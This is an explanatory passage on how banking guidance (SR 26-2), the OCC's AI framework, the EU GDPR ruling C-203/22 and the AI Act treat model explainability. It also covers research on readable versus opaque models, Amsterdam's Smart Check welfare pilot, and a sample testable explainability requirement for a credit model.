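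SR 26-2 is also not enforceable in itself. Failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote warns that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which is consistent with that footnote. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they may still criticise one that loses heavily through a model nobody had checked.

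### Models from outside suppliers

Banks buy many of their models, and suppliers often keep the details secret. The 2011 guidance told banks to obtain evidence from the supplier about a model's design, test results and limitations. If a bank could not see the code, it was to rely more on benchmarking the model and testing how its outputs changed with its inputs. The bank also had to compare the model's outputs with outcomes among its own customers.

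The 2026 text acknowledges that a supplier may withhold the code, the data or even the method, but it still describes sound practice as understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. A bank can measure performance without the supplier's help, but it can't judge development data it has never seen. The text does not say how much may remain unknown before a bank should refuse to buy the model.

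Google has argued that suppliers need not disclose proprietary details such as model code. It calls such disclosure "unnecessary and unhelpful" for judging whether a model is adequate, and says it would discourage suppliers from sharing their best technology with banks. Google sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some merit because training code reveals little about what a model has learned.

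The argument is weaker for the code that prepares the inputs, which in Rotterdam showed that the system treated caseworkers' praise and criticism alike. It fails altogether for the list of inputs, which would have revealed that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics to predict an illness that doctors were already treating. A bank that can't get the code should at least insist on a full list of inputs and an exact definition of the outcome the model predicts.

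The agencies may soon give banks more freedom in dealing with suppliers. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a September proposal that would defer more to each bank's own assessment of the risk. Comments were due by 16 November.

### Generative AI falls outside

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions step by step. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance therefore excludes the largest and least readable models, but it still covers other machine learning models, such as the lender's.

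When the agencies issued the new text, they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In June, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as a plan, although examiners had already begun asking banks how they used AI in areas such as lending. The joint request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports.

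On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that creates no new duties for banks. The title comes from the federal government's new term for AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to rate a system's risk: its explainability, the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse the decision, the decision's impact on customers or the bank's finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, and its provenance.

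An opaque system with little power may therefore worry an examiner less than a simple one that can move money. For example, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework also has an equivalent of effective challenge, under which a person who approves a system's actions must do more than click a button and needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop them.

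### A refused phone contract

The banking guidance is mainly about risk to the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a lender may lose very little money when it wrongly refuses an applicant. US laws on fair lending and consumer protection cover some of the harm to the applicant. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

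The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor adequate reasons why it could not. When she tried to enforce that decision, the court responsible for enforcement was unsure what the company had to do in practice and asked the Court of Justice.

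According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The person assessed must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how, and to challenge the decision. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only an algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

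The lender with the points model could meet these demands fairly easily. It could list the points the refused applicant gained and lost, state the threshold and name the changes that would have led to approval. The model is so small that this explanation would contain almost the whole algorithm. Rotterdam's model has 500 trees, and a printout of all their questions would be complete but useless to the person who received it.

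The words "actually applied" may cause difficulty for lenders that rely on explanation tools such as LIME, whose weights describe a simple substitute for the model rather than the procedure that produced the decision. The press release does not discuss particular tools. A lender can better support what it tells the applicant if it tests the explanation by changing "online" to "branch" and running the real model again. This test would also keep the lender from telling an applicant that a change would help when another input would still block approval.

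A general description of how the algorithm works is not enough either, because it would not have told this customer how the company used her data.

An explanation of this kind helps people contest some mistakes better than others. An applicant can see that the lender has recorded someone else's missed payment, but can't tell whether the penalty for applying online is justified, because that depends on how other borrowers repaid. A reviewer with access to those records can investigate the penalty, so the applicant's right to an explanation does not replace the review.

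### Trade secrets go to a judge or regulator

A company may object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data. The Court ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

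The company cannot settle the question just by calling its model confidential. SR 26-2 contains no comparable procedure for a bank whose supplier withholds the code, so the bank has to negotiate access or find another supplier. Under the European procedure, an authority that receives a large model still has the same difficulties as any other reviewer, and will probably need a data scientist to work out what an honest explanation would contain.

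### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for judging people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is usually both.

The provider must prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the system complies with the Act. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and cleaning of the training data, and the tests and their results. An internal reviewer would want to read it too. If the lender's builders added the online penalty by hand, the documentation should explain why.

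The provider must also give deployers instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement is fairly modest, because a loan officer can know that a score of 0.8 means a high risk of default, and that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants, without knowing how the model calculates it.

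The third duty falls on the deployer. If a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee confirm each refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

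An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from the provider's duties, so a lender should check separately when that right applies before relying on the delay.

### What the rules leave unanswered

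No single text covers all four of the reviewer's questions equally well.

| Rule | What will it output? | Why this output? | Where does it fail? | Why was it built this way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Tests over a range of inputs | How the model operates in general | Limitations and comparison with outcomes | Reasons for methods and inputs |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Testing, with less detail | Interpretability measures, as an option | Limitations and comparison with outcomes | Main design choices and assumptions |
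| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | Possibly, how different data would change one result | Yes, for the affected person | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Act: technical documentation | Test results | General logic | Test results and known limits | Design choices and reasons |
| AI Act: instructions for use | How to interpret the output | Only as far as the deployer needs | Known limitations and risks | Purpose only |
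| AI Act: individual explanation | Not addressed | Main elements of one decision | Not addressed | Not addressed |

None of these texts requires companies to understand their models completely or bans models they can't fully explain, though companies sometimes speak as if the law did. In both versions of the banking guidance, the agencies accept that some model risk remains even after rigorous validation, and advise banks to limit how they use a model or to watch it more closely. The AI Act requires enough transparency to use a system appropriately, and the Court of Justice requires enough explanation to understand and challenge an individual decision.

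A lender could therefore comply with the rules on explanation and still have a bad model. Similarly, a hospital could truthfully tell a patient how the pneumonia model had used their asthma, and the patient would have no way of knowing that the model's rule was dangerous.

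## Writing an explainability requirement that can be checked

An explainability requirement in a contract, company policy or law should specify who has to understand the model, what question they should be able to answer, and how to test whether they can. Suppose a bank's contract for a model with 500 decision trees requires only that the model be "fully explainable". The supplier delivers a SHAP ranking and calls the model explainable, but the bank's reviewer disagrees because they still can't predict a single score. The contract can't settle the dispute, because it specifies none of those three things.

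The word "fully" makes the sentence worse. Taken literally, it requires answers to all four of the reviewer's questions for every possible input. Even the lender's points model would fail, because nobody can tell from it why an applicant loses a point for applying online. A supplier who knows that no model can comply will expect the bank to accept less, and the contract doesn't specify how much less.

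Researchers have proposed more specific requirements. Some want models simple enough to read, some want evidence of how a model behaves, and others want explanations tested on the people who receive them.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an opaque model with an explanation tool attached is a poor substitute for a readable model when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader may not know which ones.

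An explanation can also predict a model's output well while giving the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race could help to predict the scores only because it is correlated with age and criminal history. The scores would be the same in either case, but a reviewer would need to look for a different fault.

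COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, the share of questionnaires with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS does. But a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could read the rules and apply them for free. Rudin sees policy as the only way to overcome this obstacle.

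She therefore proposes a rule that, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), would forbid black boxes in decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. The rule sensibly puts the work on the organisation that has the data. However, failing to find a good readable model does not prove that none exists, and "similar" needs a numerical definition. A buyer could instead require the builders to train several readable models with the same data and effort, and to deliver the best of them unless the opaque model is more accurate by more than a margin agreed in advance.

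### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tabular data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the method did. Comparisons on fixed datasets leave out this benefit, so they may underrate readable models.

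Even so, the gap between readable and opaque models on fixed datasets is sometimes large. *XNNTab* (2025) compares two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, with three opaque ones on seven datasets, using scores from 0 to 1. The better readable model came within 0.03 of the best opaque model on three datasets, came within 0.05 on two more, and fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper also presents a neural network that it describes as fully interpretable, which came within 0.004 of the best opaque model on the dataset where the gap was 0.19. The performance lost by requiring a readable model therefore depends partly on which models the buyer accepts as readable.

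*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data, including the explainable boosting machine, a GAM that learns its curves from many small decision trees. The best version of this machine had an average rank of 20.6, compared with 8.5 for the leading method. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on 51 TabArena datasets, and large models trained in advance on other tables did best. The leader's average rank was 4.3 and the best linear model's was 31.1. Rankings show how often a method wins but not by how much, so a bank can't use them to work out how many more loans it would misjudge with a lower-ranked method.

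Other work is more favorable to readable models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but adds that sets of decision trees generally beat neural networks on such data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found explainable boosting machines among the best at predicting quantities, such as a price.

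A model from a readable family, such as generalized additive models (GAMs), can still be hard to read, so a contract that merely says "use a GAM" would allow plots that practitioners can't check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that explainable boosting machines and similar methods often learn shapes too irregular for a practitioner to interpret meaningfully or check against knowledge of the field. Koike's alternative restricts the joint effect of each pair of inputs to a simple bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs that also include pairs of inputs.

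A lender can't choose between an opaque model and a readable one from averages over public datasets. If its opaque model classifies 92 per cent of applicants correctly and its best readable model 91.5 per cent, the readable one makes 50 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. The lender can weigh those 50 mistakes against the chance of spotting a rule like the one about asthma before it does harm.

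### Evidence of how the model behaves

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is enough to judge whether to trust it, without seeing inside. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen adds that reading the code is not enough for complex systems, since software engineers test large programs even when they can read every line. The philosophers Alex John London and Maya Krishnan have also questioned the demand for interpretability.

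According to Shen, trust needs a "contract" that specifies the cases the model will handle, what to measure and what counts as success. The lender might require that no more than 5 per cent of approved borrowers default in the first two years, and that the default rate for any age group stay within two percentage points of the overall rate. A supplier can pass or fail that requirement, which makes it much better than asking for a "fully explainable" model.

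Much of Shen's conclusion follows from defining trust as a forecast of measurable behaviour. Someone who wants reasons for a refusal is asking for something other than a forecast. Being able to run a model freely also does not provide the correct answers needed to check its outputs. The journalists in Rotterdam could run the welfare model as often as they liked, but they still could not tell whether it was wrong more often about women than about men.

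Shen concedes that tests need clearly defined goals and enough data, and that reading a model can reveal failures with little or no data. For example, one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture, so anyone who knew this could predict that it would miss sauce shown without a spoon. People may also recognise that a model is unfair before they can say which measure of fairness it violates.

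This advantage matters most for rare cases. Suppose the lender's model makes a serious mistake on a combination of inputs found in one application in 5,000. A random test of 3,000 applications has a 55 per cent chance of containing no such case. The lender would need to test about 15,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and might then dismiss a single bad decision as an ordinary error. A reviewer who saw a strange dip in a GAM's curve could test applications in that range within minutes.

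But reading the curves helps only if the reader recognises what is strange. A doctor would probably question the asthma rule, while a data scientist might not. Someone testing an opaque model can also invent rare cases, but has no curves to suggest them. A requirement can call for a random sample to measure the error rate and a separate set of unusual cases written by people who know the field.

### Explanations tested on their audience

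The third proposal starts from what different people need. A reviewer is looking for faults, a loan officer needs to know when to overrule the model, and an applicant may want to correct a record or improve their chances next time. According to *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025), end users tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that an organisation uses a model, what data the model uses and whether outsiders have audited it.

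One can argue that people deserve reasons even when a model's results are good. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 80 out of 1,000 good borrowers and a readable one refuses 100. A person the opaque model refuses without a reason can't check whether the lender used someone else's missed payment, and has no say in a decision that affects their life. A defender of the opaque model can answer that 20 more people get their loans. The two sides disagree about what a lender owes its applicants, and no experiment can settle that.

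The law already requires some explanations. The ruling in C-203/22 gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and Shen notes that American lenders must name the main factors when they refuse credit. A duty to give reasons does not always require a readable model, because a lender can sometimes find the reasons for an opaque model's decision by changing details in the application and running the model again.

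The main objection is that people can understand and accept a false explanation. Testing an explanation on its audience shows whether they understood it, but someone still has to check it against the model. Getting developers to write explanations that other people can use is also a practical problem.

Abba Omar and colleagues studied that problem with 124 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some experience as data scientists. Each student spent about eight hours on explanations for a smartphone device that uses photographs of the eye to grade damage from diabetes from 0 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were short, and others listed detailed requirements, including plain language at an American eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. The versions also gave the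 purpose of the explanations as preserving people's dignity or helping people work with the AI, or gave no purpose.

Of the participants, 98 per cent highlighted parts of the eye image, and many did not say how to read the highlights. One printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The researchers judged that 68 per cent had explained individual results in a way that at least a machine learning expert could follow. Only 2 per cent had written explanations that were clear to people without technical training, such as patients and nurses.

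The wording of the policy made no significant difference to the clarity of the explanations, but the detailed version led more people to include simple items, such as how to report a problem. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every version required it. Thirty-one participants claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, and the researchers agreed with only two of them. One participant objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

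The researchers judged clarity themselves, without testing the explanations on patients, so the 2 per cent figure depends on how strict they were. The participants had no medical experts to consult, and their grades did not depend on which policy they received. A company that could lose a contract might try harder. Still, the result is good reason to doubt that words such as "clear" and "meaningful" will have much effect on their own. The requirement should name the intended readers and make the developer test the explanation on them before release.

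### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam did much of what all three proposals call for. It chose a readable model for checking welfare applications, tested its behaviour on different groups and consulted benefit recipients. The model, Smart Check, was meant to send fewer applicants for investigation while finding more applications with serious errors.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam preferred an explainable algorithm to more opaque ones. It chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

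The model's design gave outsiders something concrete to examine. The city handed over several versions, and journalists used them to see how the model would score an invented applicant. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, although a list of inputs would have allowed the same discussion about an opaque model. The council still wanted the project stopped. Explaining the model's curves could not answer its objection that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

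None of the 15 inputs recorded nationality, so the curves could not show directly how the model treated applicants without Dutch citizenship. The city had to run the model and compare the results by group. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
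| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for applicants without Dutch citizenship, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. A requirement that a model be "fair" therefore has the same defect as a requirement that it be "fully explainable", unless the requirement specifies the measure. Amsterdam chose the share of each group wrongly flagged. It then reweighted the past cases used in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

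The city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Some of that reversal may be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, which is also about 22 per cent more. The gap would be 2.25 percentage points, and the margin of error, about 3.1 points, would be too large to establish a difference.

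The pilot also increased the number of investigations, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

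Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Because of this difference, a reviewer could have read every curve correctly and still misunderstood the score. Suppose half the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications needed investigation, and the scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. For real applications, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives about 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

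The documentation had faults too. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, lists it as out of use. The entry was last edited in September 2025 but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, contrary to the pilot's findings.

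Amsterdam did not run an opaque model alongside Smart Check, so we don't know whether one would have done better. The case shows that a city can choose a readable model, disclose a lot about it and still find that it works badly on new applicants. It also shows why a requirement should state what the model has to outperform. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

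### A sample requirement

The clauses below show how a lender could turn these lessons into a requirement for a credit model. Another buyer might reasonably choose higher or lower numbers.

1. *Prediction.* A data scientist from outside the building team gets five working days with the model's files, documentation and explanation tools. An independent colleague then picks 50 new applications at random and changes one or two inputs in each. Without running the model, the data scientist writes down whether each change will raise or lower the score. At least 45 answers must be right.
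2. *Behaviour.* The reviewer tests the model on applications that the builders did not use, and reports errors for each group with the number of cases. The report compares the model with the lender's current process and with the best readable model the builders could train.
3. *Reasons for applicants.* Twenty people without technical training each read the explanation of a refusal. At least 16 must correctly state which information counted against the applicant and what change would have led to approval. The lender confirms the answer by running the changed application.
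4. *Known gaps.* The builders list what they do not know, including design choices whose reasons nobody recorded and groups with fewer than 100 training cases. For each gap, the lender states how it will limit or monitor the model's use.
5. *Access to the builders.* For as long as the lender uses the model, someone who helped build it answers the reviewer's questions in writing within five working days. Before the last such person leaves, the reviewer interviews them and adds anything still unexplained to the list of gaps.
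6. *Retesting.* Approval covers one trained model, its threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. If any of these changes, the lender repeats the tests on new cases and corrects every published description.
7. *Failure.* If the model fails a test, the lender does not use it for decisions until it passes. The builders may simplify the model or improve the documentation. A second attempt at the prediction test needs new cases and a new data scientist, because the first has learned from the answers.

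The colleague who prepares the prediction test should include 25 changes that raise the score and 25 that lower it. If 45 of the 50 changes raised the score, someone could pass by answering "raise" every time. Someone could also get many answers right by common sense, since anyone would expect a missed payment to count against an applicant, so a second person who knows lending but has not seen the model should take the same test. If that person gets 44 right, the data scientist's score of 45 is almost no evidence that the documentation helped.

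### How much 45 out of 50 proves

Forty-five correct answers out of 50 is 90 per cent, but another 50 cases might give a different result. The data scientist's success rate over many such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent (the 95 per cent interval, calculated by Wilson's method). The table shows how much a larger test with the same 90 per cent pass mark would narrow this range.

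| Cases | Pass mark | 95% interval for someone who just passes | Chance of passing for someone who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 22% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 3% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | Less than 0.1% |

Someone guessing would almost never get 45 out of 50, so the small test easily rules out complete ignorance. It is much worse at separating a fairly good understanding from a very good one. It can also be unfair to a capable data scientist, since someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would fail it in about 38 per cent of attempts. To be fairly sure of passing people at that level, the lender should set the pass mark below 90 per cent and use more cases.

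If each prediction takes two minutes, 50 cases take 1 hour 40 minutes, 200 take under seven hours and 500 take more than two working days. For a model that decides thousands of loans, 200 cases seem worth the time. The lender could divide them among four data scientists, because one person's result shows only what that person understood. With 50 cases each, their individual scores would be imprecise, but a large difference between them would suggest that the documentation works only for readers with a particular background.
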